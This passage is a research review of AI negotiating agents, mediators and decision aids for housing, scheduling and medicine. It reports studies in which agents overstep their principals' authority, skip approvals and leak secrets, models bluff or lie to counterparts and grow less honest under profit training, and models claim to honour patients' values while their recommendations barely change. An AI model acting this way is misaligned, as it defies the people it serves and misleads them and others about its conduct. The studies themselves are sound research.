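In Project Deal, agents never consulted their principals, and Anthropic notes that agents in the real world shouldn't work that way. In Liu's benchmark, the principal sets two thresholds instead of one. A bicycle seller might let the agent accept $65 or more on its own, tell it to ask about lower offers down to $50, and forbid anything below that. The agent also needs the principal's approval before sharing some documents. Each time it asks, it uses one of its ten turns.

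The benchmark counts a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reaches an acceptable deal, or walks away when there is none, without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. The rule-based agent succeeded in 92% of scenarios, though its author knew how the scenarios were built. The language models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. Across all the models, 48% of the deals they made involved at least one of these violations, which a company that counted only completed deals would miss.

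Agents skipped a required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. In 30% of the situations, the principal announced a stricter limit partway through, and 13% of the deals made after that met the old limit but not the new one.

These were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, run with reasoning switched off or set low. Current flagship models would probably do better, as they did in the supply-chain test, but the benchmark didn't include them. For one small model, Qwen3.5 9B, Liu added a program that blocked any unapproved commitment. It stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals but none of the leaks, because it didn't check the messages. A developer could prevent the model from leaking the exact limit by keeping it in the program and out of the model's prompt, but the model would then have to bargain without that limit.

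Fixed thresholds are easy to enforce, but unlike the value of information, they don't account for how sure the agent is. Suppose a buyer offers $60 for the bicycle. The agent thinks the bicycle is worth $40 to its owner with probability 0.75, and $80 with probability 0.25 because she may be attached to it. Accepting without asking her gains her 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = $10 on average. If the agent asks first, it sells only when the sale is good for her, which gains her 0.75 × 20 = $15 on average, so the question is worth $5. As in the hotel example, it would be worth less if the agent were surer of the answer, or if the buyer might leave while the owner is in a meeting.

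Half of the items in Project Deal sold for $12 or less, so asking the employees about every purchase would have caused them more trouble than it saved. Asking is easier to justify for something few people need two of, such as the duplicate snowboard.

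## Inferring the other side's preferences in a negotiation

An agent that understands its principal perfectly can still miss a good deal if it misjudges what the counterparty wants. Suppose A and B are negotiating a price and a delivery date. Getting its way on price is worth 8 points to A, and on delivery 2. For B, price is worth 3 and delivery 7. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5. If A gets its price and B gets its delivery date, A gets 8 and B gets 7.

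Both do better with the trade, but A can propose it only if it knows or guesses that B cares more about delivery. If B's scores were also 8 and 2, every division would add up to 10 points, and learning B's priorities would create no value for the pair. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, measure how much room two sides have for such trades:

potential = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

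Here a and b are the two lists of scores, a · b is the sum of their products issue by issue, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared scores. The measure is 0 when both sides care about the issues in the same proportions, and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. For A and B it is 1 − 38 / (8.25 × 7.62), or 0.39.

A 1996 analysis of 32 studies found that negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue still failed to agree on it in one deal out of five, according to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026).

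### Evidence from offers and from words

A could simply ask, but B has reasons to answer selectively. Still, B's offers and remarks both carry evidence about its priorities, and a program can combine them with Bayes' rule:

P(priorities | offer, statement) ∝ P(priorities) × P(offer | priorities) × P(statement | priorities)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that, for given priorities, what B says does not depend on what it offers.

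Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, use a language model to obtain the last term. The model reduces each remark to a target, such as an issue or a comparison between two options, and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". "We need the parts by March" would become a preference for the delivery issue. The probability of such a remark is the issue's share of the speaker's total score, so it is 7/10 if B scores delivery at 7 and the other issue at 3, and 3/10 if those scores are reversed.

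The method assumes that negotiators ask for a lot at first and concede gradually, so the likelihood of an offer depends on how much it would be worth to B. Suppose B opens by demanding its delivery date and half of what it wants on price. That offer is worth 8.5 to a B that cares more about delivery, but only 6.5 to a B that cares more about price, which would probably have demanded more on price. If the first kind of B is three times as likely to make the offer, A's estimate that B cares more about delivery rises from 50% to 75%. The remark about March then raises it to 88%.

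Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated negotiation over a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 suited at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and three suited all six. GPT-4.1 played every party, and they ran each method 500 times.

| How the agents estimated the others' preferences | Deal suited all six | Deal suited at least five |
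|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | 37% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 guessed the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Offers only | 56% | 92% |
| Offers and statements | 62% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from tracking offers, which automated negotiators did long before language models. Using statements as well as offers made full agreement more common and partial agreement slightly less common. It also reduced the average squared error in the leading party's estimates from 189 to 159. GPT-4.1's direct guesses were nearly as accurate, at 163, yet the agents that used them reached fewer deals than agents with no estimates. With every method, an acceptable deal came up in at least 93% of negotiations, so the better estimates helped the agents settle on such a deal more than they helped them find one.

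Multiplying evidence remark by remark works less well if the language model has to supply the likelihoods itself. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, used 150 conversations in which people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person had one of six possible priority orders for the three items. When a trained Llama 3.1 8B scored each order against the whole conversation so far, its mean squared error was 0.085, compared with 0.139 for treating all six as equally likely. When it scored only the newest remark and a program multiplied the scores together, the error was at least 0.176, worse than making no inference. A remark like "that works for me" probably reveals little without the offer it answers.

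### When the other side bluffs

Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful, but B has a reason to bluff. If A believes that B's scores are 7 for price and 3 for delivery, B can present any concession on price as a sacrifice and ask for something in return. A might then agree to give B its delivery date and a third of the price issue, believing that each side gets 5.3 points. B actually gets 8, one more than in the honest trade, while A gets 5.3 instead of 8.

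The table shows what happens to A's estimate if B makes the same opening offer and then talks about its priorities.

| Evidence | Probability that B cares more about delivery |
|---|---|
| The offer alone | 75% |
| The offer and a true remark that delivery matters | 88% |
| The offer and a false remark that price matters | 56% |
| The offer and two such false remarks | 36% |
| The same, if A expects one remark in four to state the reverse of the truth | 57% |

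Each repetition counts as new evidence, so B can repeat a claim until it outweighs what the offer revealed. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving statements less weight when they conflict with the speaker's offers. As the last row shows, even a fixed allowance for lying limits how far repetition can shift A's estimate, but the true remark would then raise the estimate only to 82%. Bluffing is also risky for B. If A concludes that both sides care mainly about price, it may see no trade to make and settle for the middle, which gives B 5 instead of 7.

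Offers are harder to fake because the other side may accept them. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, high-demand buyers who moved first asked for 77.8 units on average, compared with 41.6 for low-demand buyers, so the first offer largely revealed their demand level. The researchers also classified the buyers' reasoning. High-demand buyers, who stood to gain by pretending, tried to pass for low-demand ones in about 14% of their turns, compared with 1% for the reverse.

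A program might also detect a false declaration by comparing it with the rest of the conversation. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) tested this with a system that recommends divisions of goods. The researchers swapped some parties' top two declared priorities but left the true order in the dialogue. Using the dialogue improved the recommendations only slightly, and did so even when every declaration was true. The system had shown no such benefit on real negotiations.

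Language models often mislead each other without gaining from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew its own limit and only the range in which its counterpart's limit fell. GPT-5.2 rated the informed agents' honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. Yet the uninformed agents took 58% to 70% of the available gain. In about two-thirds of these negotiations, the uninformed agent opened with a demand beyond the other side's true limit. The informed agents made milder opening demands and conceded more.

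This seems to conflict with Erdogan and colleagues' single-offer experiment, in which better-informed sellers earned more. Knowledge may be easier to exploit in one final offer than over several rounds.

Training can make deception profitable. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise profit as a buyer or as a seller, it got better prices and became less honest, although the reward didn't depend on honesty. After one version of the seller training, the average price was higher than the untrained buyer could afford.

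Even without such training, lying may bring a small advantage. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate exercises based on business-school courses. Across 3,270 deals covering several issues, an agent that told one more lie per message than its counterpart got a share about 3 percentage points larger. This is a correlation, and it relies on another language model to identify the lies.

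### Knowing the preferences without profiting from them

An accurate estimate of the other side's priorities helps only if the agent can use it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Salesforce in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, delivery time and warranty, and each had its own randomly drawn weights for those terms. In some conditions, the prompt removed most of the need for inference by telling one or both agents which terms the other considered critical, important or flexible. It also told them to demand something in return for any concession on a term the other side badly wanted.

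The table gives the average results of 100 negotiations per condition, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

| Who had the list | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the list clearly helped the buyer. The seller's score fell, but by so little that chance could explain it. Giving the buyer the list made almost no difference to either side. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, and the buyer again gained when only the seller had the list, by 0.070 compared with 0.069 with Qwen.

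The agents had noticed the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning and compared them with the other side's five most important features. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time, which is not very impressive given that their prompts listed the other side's priorities. Agents without a list also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence that they could infer priorities from the conversation.

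The researchers then looked at individual turns where an agent's offer moved towards what it believed the other side wanted, and checked whether the offer also improved the agent's own top priorities, as a good trade would. The agent's own gain was usually near zero or negative, and it tended to be worst for whichever side had exclusive information. This measure would miss a favour that the other side repaid later, but the final deals show little sign of repayment. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got nearly the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

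In the two-issue example, this is like A learning that B cares about delivery, conceding the date, and still meeting B halfway on price. A then gets 4 and B gets 8.5. The total rises from 10 to 12.5, but A would have been better off not knowing B's priorities.

The first price that either agent mentioned predicted the final price, but the agents' actual weights on price were only weakly related to it. This suggests the agents mostly adjusted numbers already mentioned instead of looking for trades.

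A second experiment tested an obvious remedy by requiring both agents to fill in a plan before every offer, stating what they would give up, what they wanted in return, and why. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. Each plan made sense on its own, but the plans were incompatible with each other. In one case, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering free accessories in exchange for lowering the allowance to $5,000.

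The prompts emphasized that any acceptable deal was better than none, which may have made the agents more accommodating than they needed to be. Both models also date from 2025, when some other models were much better at finding trades. In a job-offer exercise, Zhu and colleagues found that two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% of the highest possible joint gain, compared with 87% for pairs of business-school students who had taken a negotiation course.

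Zhu and colleagues also had models keep private notes on the counterpart's priorities and constraints. The notes alone clearly raised the joint gain for three of 12 models, and notes with a plan for each round did so for six. The plans called for changing tactics when an approach had failed and resisting offers worse than the counterpart's best one so far. These results fit the Salesforce finding that knowing the other side's preferences is not enough, but they suggest that a plan can help if it is better than a give-and-take template.

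A model's written beliefs about the other side don't always guide its behaviour. Cui and Lin trained a small model to write down its probabilities for the other side's priorities before acting. When they replaced those probabilities with the correct answer, the model's action changed on only 1.5% of turns.

### A neutral model after the deal

Another approach is to give both sides' information to a model that isn't bargaining for either. In 1985, Howard Raiffa proposed that negotiators first reach a deal by themselves and then let a neutral third party look for one they both prefer. Yang and Nyarko tested this with GPT-4.1 as the third party. They call the model an information fiduciary, meaning that it must not use what people confide in it against them.

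In one study, 344 adults in the United States negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake and a small business owner wanted it. In the comparison group, the deal was final. In the other group, the model interviewed each person privately for three minutes about what they wanted. A second step used both interviews to write a revised agreement, which took effect only if both people accepted it.

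Of the 75 pairs who received a proposal, 65 accepted it. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 for the 319 participants who reached a deal and completed the survey. The effect size is the difference between average ratings, measured in standard deviations.

| Rating | Deal was final | With the model | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.44 |
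| Agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.40 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.38 |
| Other side is probably satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.26 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.03 |

The model kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and instead added other terms, mostly about when and how to pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of those pairs had included any such terms in their own deal. In terms of the two-issue example, many people had negotiated over price without ever raising delivery.

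Yang and Nyarko take the acceptance rate as a sign that the proposals left at least one side better off and neither worse off. This claims more than the evidence supports, because people may accept a sensible payment schedule that is worth almost nothing to them, and nobody scored the deals in points. The comparison group also had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed or from the study's promise of "win-win improvements". A better comparison group would have been interviewed but had its deal left unchanged.

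The acceptance rate is still high compared with earlier attempts. Yang and Nyarko describe a 2016 study of negotiation software in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it afterwards. That software relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and the pairs had to reopen talks to change their deal. By contrast, the interviews captured what people wanted after the deal, and accepting took one click.

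### Why a mediator may succeed where a bargaining agent does not

A mediator doesn't have to infer priorities from guarded offers, and it can write both halves of a trade into one document. The buyer and seller in the car experiment had to assemble a trade over many turns while each tried to steer it. The models' tendency to accommodate is also less likely to do harm when the model is a mediator. In the car sale, giving both sides information raised their combined score from 1.096 to 1.148, but the sellers did not benefit. A mediator can aim for that larger total, and each side can keep its existing deal by vetoing a new one.

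The timing of a disclosure also matters. A buyer who admits to an urgent deadline before the price is settled invites the seller to charge more. Afterwards, the admission can only help the two sides arrange a quicker transfer. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. Only 42% recommended it before the auction, when doing so could lower their price, compared with 94% of the winners afterwards.

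Hale and Gratch compared AI mediators with human ones. Participants played a seller in a dispute with a GPT-4o buyer over a basketball jersey, and either GPT-5 or an untrained person mediated. Both could see each side's stated priorities. GPT-5 suggested more trade-offs and was better at reducing negative emotion. It also achieved higher joint gains where trades were possible, but this difference was only marginally significant. The sellers' priorities before and after the dispute had a correlation of just 0.58, so even a complete list of priorities may become outdated during mediation.

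Each side has to trust the mediator not to reveal its secrets, even indirectly through a proposal. If a revised agreement suddenly requires a transfer by Friday, the seller may guess that the buyer has a deadline. This does little harm once the price is fixed, but it could weaken the buyer's position if the two negotiate again. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which this issue arises earlier, because a model interviews both sides before the joint session and reports to a human mediator while everything is still open to bargaining.

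The parties also have to trust the mediator to divide the gains fairly, which the veto doesn't guarantee. Suppose A and B have met halfway at 5 points each, and B falsely tells the mediator that it cares mostly about price. The mediator could propose the same deal as before, which looks even but gives A 5.3 points and B 8. A would accept because 5.3 is more than 5. We can't tell from the web-domain experiment how often people misreport their preferences, because nobody checked what they told the model against their instructions.

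Finally, both sides have to trust the company that runs the model. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a platform can't be loyal to its users while it owes loyalty to shareholders who profit from their data. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that the law already governs many people who owe duties to several parties at once. Yang and Nyarko consider Khan and Pozen's objection weaker in their case because their mediator doesn't make money from what it learns. A commercial service would have to promise not to profit from this information and keep that promise, since its records would contain both sides' deadlines, priorities and perhaps their limits.

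## Decision support for medical, housing and scheduling choices

Someone choosing a home or a treatment may struggle because their own wishes conflict, whereas in a negotiation the main obstacle is usually what the other side wants. A quiet flat may be far from work, and the operation most likely to cure a cancer may have the worst side effects. Such choices also come up rarely, so an assistant has little past behaviour to learn from, and mistakes are hard to undo.

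Scheduling a meeting is lower-stakes than choosing medical treatment or housing, because people do it every week and can usually move the meeting. But a calendar shows when someone met, not why, so it also reveals little about what they want.

### Finding a home by comparing pairs

Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, built a system for people looking for a home. As in OPEN, a language model handles the conversation and a statistical model estimates the preferences. The system goes through four steps:

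1. A language model plays an estate agent and asks the user up to five questions. It returns limits, such as a maximum price and a minimum floor area, and ranks the features of a home by how much they matter to the user.
2. A program turns the ranking into weights and uses them to answer five comparisons between random listings on the user's behalf. These answers serve as the prior.
3. The system shows the user two homes and asks which is better. It can do this 25 times.
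4. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the user's utility function, which can also rank homes that come onto the market later.

The last two steps are a form of preferential Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding what someone likes best when they can compare options but can't put a number on them. The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which gives every possible home an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. It can represent tastes that a weighted sum can't, such as a liking for medium-sized flats. The probability that the user prefers home a to home b is

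P(a over b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / σ)

Here Φ turns the gap in utility into a probability, much as the logit formula does, and σ is larger for less consistent users. If the gap equals σ, the user picks the better home 84% of the time.

The system next asks the user to compare the pair of homes whose better option has the highest expected utility. Suppose two homes are each known to be worth 5, so the better one is worth 5. Two others are each equally likely to be worth 2 or 8, independently of each other. They also average 5, but the better of them has a three in four chance of being worth 8, so its expected utility is 6.5. The system therefore asks about this second pair first. Unlike expected information gain, this rule doesn't ask about homes the user would clearly dislike.

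Twenty-five comparisons are few for a dozen features, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each home's features into six numbers and can reconstruct the features from them. This works because features such as floor area, rooms and bathrooms tend to be correlated. The system searches among the compressed descriptions, so the homes it shows may not exist.

The researchers used 94,815 listings from Madrid and about 1,500 from Munich. They describe both datasets as rentals, but the average price in Madrid was about €396,000, so those homes were for sale. In the main tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played four kinds of user, including a student on a tight budget and a parent of two. The language model read a description of the user and wrote the limits and the ranking directly, without an interview, so the tests don't show whether it could have obtained them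 by asking.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each version ordered correctly, using 50 homes set aside for testing. Guessing would score 50%.

| Features | Source of the prior | Madrid | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed weights, set by hand | 53.9% | 54.4% |
| Compressed | Fixed weights, set by hand | 60.5% | 49.2% |
| Compressed | Weights from the language model | 48.8% | 47.6% |
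| Compressed | Ranking from the language model | 61.3% | 56.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the language model's ranking improved accuracy by 25%. This is the relative gain from 48.8%, the accuracy when the language model supplied the weights itself, to 61.3%. The 48.8% result was no better than guessing. Compared with weights that the researchers wrote by hand and applied to everyone, the ranking gained 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. In Madrid, compressing the features helped far more than the ranking did. In Munich, the result for fixed weights on compressed features had a margin of error of 22 points, which is too imprecise to support a conclusion either way.

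The fixed weights favoured low prices, which probably suited all four users. Eichelbeck and colleagues expect these weights to do worse with a more varied population. The system may also lose some of the information in the ranking. The published formula draws each weight at random around zero, with a wider spread for features near the top of the list. If a student ranks price first, price therefore tends to get a larger weight, but that weight is as likely to favour expensive homes as cheap ones.

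The limits from the interview carry a different risk because the system shows only homes that meet them. A buyer who asks for at least 80 square metres may never see a 76-square-metre flat with a garden that they would have preferred, and comparing the homes shown would not reveal the mistake.

### How a wish becomes a constraint

In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) dealt more directly with the difference between limits and preferences. They first asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled in a week. For each of 114 meetings, participants wrote a request as they would to a chatbot, looked at the times an ordinary calendar tool suggested, and noted what was wrong with them.

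The first requests left out the meeting's length 57% of the time and the time frame 28%. Just over half of the 211 preferences that followed were about the time or day. Others depended on facts that weren't in any calendar, such as having to collect a child from school or being happy to give up a blocked-out afternoon.

The researchers then built MeetMate, which asks for the attendees and the length in a form and leaves the rest to conversation. When the user types a wish, a language model decides whether to add a constraint, remove one or change its priority. It checks whether the system has the data it needs, then writes a short program that labels every possible time as acceptable or not. An ordinary solver picks the time with the highest score:

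score(t) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(t)

Here fᵢ(t) is 1 if time t satisfies wish i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight on that wish. The language model sets the order of priority from the user's wording. In one of the paper's examples, a wish with the word "need" gets priority 1, and the same wish with "if possible" gets priority 4. The weights make each wish count for more than the ones below it.

Suppose a meeting organiser has four wishes, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The organiser wants Maria, Anton and Jennifer to attend, and wants to meet before 11. Everyone is free at two o'clock, but Anton can't come at ten. If the organiser "needs" an early meeting, that wish gets 8, and Maria, Anton and Jennifer get 4, 2 and 1. Ten o'clock then scores 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, and two o'clock scores 7. If the organiser wants an early meeting "if possible", Maria, Anton and Jennifer get 8, 4 and 2, and the early start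 gets 1. Ten o'clock then scores 11 and two o'clock 14, so the meeting moves to the afternoon.

The solver can break any of these constraints if necessary. It satisfies the top wish whenever some time allows it, but still returns a time when none does. A strict constraint would leave the user with no suggestion in that case.

When a scheduling system confuses needs with preferences, the harm depends on which it mistakes for the other. If it treats a mild dislike of afternoons as a need, it will drop a colleague from the meeting to avoid an afternoon slot, and the organiser may never learn that a better time existed. If it treats collecting a child as a mild preference, it will schedule the meeting at pickup time to satisfy something unimportant. The second mistake is easier to spot because the bad time appears on the screen.

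The user's wording also doesn't reliably indicate the right class. When ten people from the diary study tried MeetMate, one asked for a 15-minute break after two hours of meetings, then described several situations in which it wouldn't matter. Another insisted throughout that the first available time was best, but turned down a meeting at half past five after starting work at seven. Rules that sounded firm had exceptions, which emerged only when participants considered a particular time. This may be why seven of the ten preferred to see several suggestions at once.

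GPT-4 was more reliable at translating a wish into code than at judging whether the system had enough information to handle it. In a separate test on wishes from the diaries, over 95% of GPT-4's programs ran. About 95% of the time slots they marked as acceptable were acceptable, and they found about 94% of all acceptable slots. GPT-4 and GPT-3 correctly judged whether the system had enough information only about 80% of the time.

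The user study, which ran on GPT-3, produced 14 errors in a small number of sessions. Six errors came from faulty logic in the program, such as scheduling a meeting before 11 when the user had asked for after 11. In two others, the model used a different start time for the afternoon from the one the user meant. Participants couldn't see the programs or the list of priorities, so they guessed at the cause. One blamed their own phrasing and reworded the request.

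Current models would rarely reverse an inequality, but they still can't tell from the request alone what time a user means by "afternoon". A list that labels each preference "must" or "would like", and lets the user change the label, would fix many of these problems without a better model.

### Acknowledging a patient's values and acting on them

In medicine, a model can state a patient's wish correctly and still give it too little weight. Basu (2026) tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with two cases drawn from US Medicaid patient records. One patient was on chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added one sentence from the patient to each case, for example that quality of life matters more than length of life.

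Each case had 13 versions: one with no stated preference, and two with opposite preferences on each of six subjects, such as risk, cost and the burden of treatment. Four models recommended a treatment for every version, for a total of 104 trials. They also rated how aggressive each recommendation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and reported whether they had acknowledged the patient's values.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
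|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 63% |

Whenever a patient stated values, all four models reported acknowledging them. Three models also always reported that the values had influenced the recommendation. DeepSeek-R1 reported this in 95% of trials, although its recommendations shifted the most. A model's statement that it has considered a preference is therefore poor evidence that the preference affected its recommendation.

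The size of the gap is less certain. Basu reports shifts of 3% to 7% of the largest possible, but a shift of 0.5 to 1.1 points is 13% to 27% of the 4 points the scale allows. Two of the models also started at 2, so they could move only one point towards gentler treatment. A small shift can also be right, since someone with chest pain may need the same urgent tests whatever they think about costs. Shifts in the wrong direction are more worrying, but the models rated their own recommendations, and no doctor checked whether a higher rating meant more aggressive care.

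Basu then tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on the heart case. Making the model score each treatment against the patient's values raised correct shifts from four to five of the eight relevant statements (50% to 63%), and so did making it disclose its own leanings. Having the model list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the shifts. None of the differences was statistically significant.

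Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used far more cases in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, giving 12 models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options and a statement of what the patient or their representative wanted. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let them go.

The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models usually discussed the values on both sides but then chose the same option nearly every time they were given the case. A patient who asks the same model for a second opinion will therefore probably get the same recommendation.

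The models responded to what the patient wanted at least sometimes. Three of them changed fewer than 9% of their decisions when the researchers reworded the cases, compared with 23% when the researchers reversed the values in a case.

Chandak and colleagues also used the pattern of choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to the patient's autonomy, compared with benefit, harm and fairness. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 44%, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave it between 6% and 13%. These percentages depend on which value each option was labelled as promoting, and when other physicians relabelled the cases, only two models kept the same order of priorities. Most models' overall profiles still fell within the range of individual physicians. However, a hospital system may use the same model for every patient, so patients may not be able to switch models as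 they can switch physicians.

A model's recommendation can also change when the patient's preferences stay the same. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three models' recommendations for unruptured brain aneurysms with those of a team of specialists. ChatGPT leaned towards intervention more than the specialists did, regardless of how the researchers presented the case. Gemini did so when the case was written in the third person, but not when it was written in the patient's own voice. A test of whether a model follows patients' preferences therefore has to separate the effect of those preferences from the effect of how they are expressed.

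### How patients use models over time

Patients already use general-purpose language models for medical advice. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients in China keep diaries for four weeks. Their conditions ranged from broken legs to cancer. Of 587 entries about seeking advice, 478 involved only a language model, 80 involved both a model and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician.

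Some of the patients used models to prepare for a choice. A woman with thyroid cancer used one to compare three surgical options before her operation. Another patient, whose doctor had recommended a course of light and ozone therapy, decided to have only one round after reading in a model's response that more could cause damage. Her doctor later agreed that this was a viable plan. A third was under pressure to accept surgery the same day because the hospital might not have a bed later, but she took time to talk to her family and consult a model first.

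In these examples the patient asked most of the questions. The model supplied the options and their risks, and the patient worked out what she cared about. That may work well, but it depends on the patient knowing what to ask. However, eighteen of the 25 reported that a model had helped them describe their symptoms to a doctor, so models can sometimes draw out information.

The long period also exposed problems that would not appear in a single conversation. One patient complained that the model forgot what she had asked the day before and contradicted its own advice. Another wanted help with care at home but kept being told to see a doctor.

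The participants were 25 on average and already used language models. Cao and colleagues also excluded ten people whose entries were too brief or off topic, which may have removed some of those who found the models least useful. The study shows ways that keen users fit a model into their care, but not whether doing so led to treatment that suited them better.

### The case for asking before the appointment

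The best argument for such tools is that clinicians often have no time to ask patients what they prefer. *AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* describes lack of time as a major obstacle to shared decision-making in Germany, even though German law supports it. A model can interview a patient at home for as long as the patient likes, and the clinician can read the result in seconds.

A large trial shows that chatbot interviews can work for taking medical histories. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist with or without a chatbot interview beforehand. The interview took about three and a half minutes, and the specialist spent about 15 seconds reading the report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average with the chatbot and 4.4 without it.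 Patients who used the chatbot rated ease of communication 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among those who didn't, and found their doctors more attentive.

The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and history, but not about what they wanted from treatment. Doctors may not have used the time it saved to discuss this either, since specialists in the trial saw about 15% more patients per shift than comparable colleagues. A hospital that wants doctors to discuss patients' values has to reserve time for it.

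There is less evidence from tools that ask about values. *PreCare* (2025) presents an assistant for advance care planning, in which people decide what care they would want if they became too ill to say. Studies with 38 users and with medical professionals suggested that the assistant helped people reflect on their values and the consequences of their decisions. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored AI agents for the same kind of planning with 15 people, six of whom could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them and so had a strong reason to record their wishes.

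According to The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload*, conversations with AI assistance reduced patients' anxiety and brought up concerns that nobody had addressed in a randomised trial in prostate cancer. These conversations took place before surgery, though, when patients had probably already made the main choice.

Basic preference elicitation may not require a language model. VOICE, a tool for older adults with advanced cancer, asks seven questions about which considerations matter most and least, and takes up to eight minutes. *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* sets out a pilot trial of it. A conversation could uncover concerns that a questionnaire leaves out, but showing that this leads to better choices would require a trial comparing the two.

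### When a summary passes for consent

Informed consent requires a patient to understand the options and their risks, and to choose freely. A model can write a clear paragraph saying that the patient values independence, accepts a moderate risk and prefers surgery. The patient may recognise her values in it and sign without understanding what the surgery involves. A busy doctor may then take the paragraph as proof that the discussion has happened.

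A small pilot trial suggests that people can feel readier to decide without learning much more. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, people considering a test for hereditary cancer scored 33 out of 100 for conflict about their decision if they had used the chatbot, and 53 if they hadn't. Their knowledge of genetic testing rose by 0.6 points out of 10 with the chatbot and 0.4 without it. The trial was too small to be conclusive, and less conflict is a benefit in itself, but a clinic that measured only how comfortable people felt would have overestimated how much the chatbot taught them.

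Patients also have trouble noticing what a summary leaves out. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, a review of earlier studies, found that ChatGPT could simplify consent forms while keeping them medically and legally sufficient. Medical professionals were generally more critical of the results than lay readers were. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a similar split over decision aids. Patients often found them clear and useful, while clinicians worried about missing risk factors and outdated information.

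Many patients already sign forms they haven't understood when no chatbot is involved, so a doctor's rushed explanation isn't necessarily better. But a polished document from a chatbot could remove the hesitation that would have prompted someone to ask another question.

Two simple checks would help. The clinician can ask the patient to explain in her own words what each option would mean for her, as the report from VOICE encourages patients to do. The clinician can also rerun the case with the opposite preference. If the model still recommends surgery and still cites the patient's values as the reason, those values probably didn't determine the recommendation.

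## When the assistant changes or replaces the user's preferences

An assistant that recommends surgery regardless of what the patient values replaces her preferences with its own. An assistant can also change what people want, or what they say they want, by how it asks questions. Both can happen by accident, but some assistants have an incentive to steer users, because an advertiser pays for it or because training rewarded them for winning users' approval.

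### How the question changes the answer

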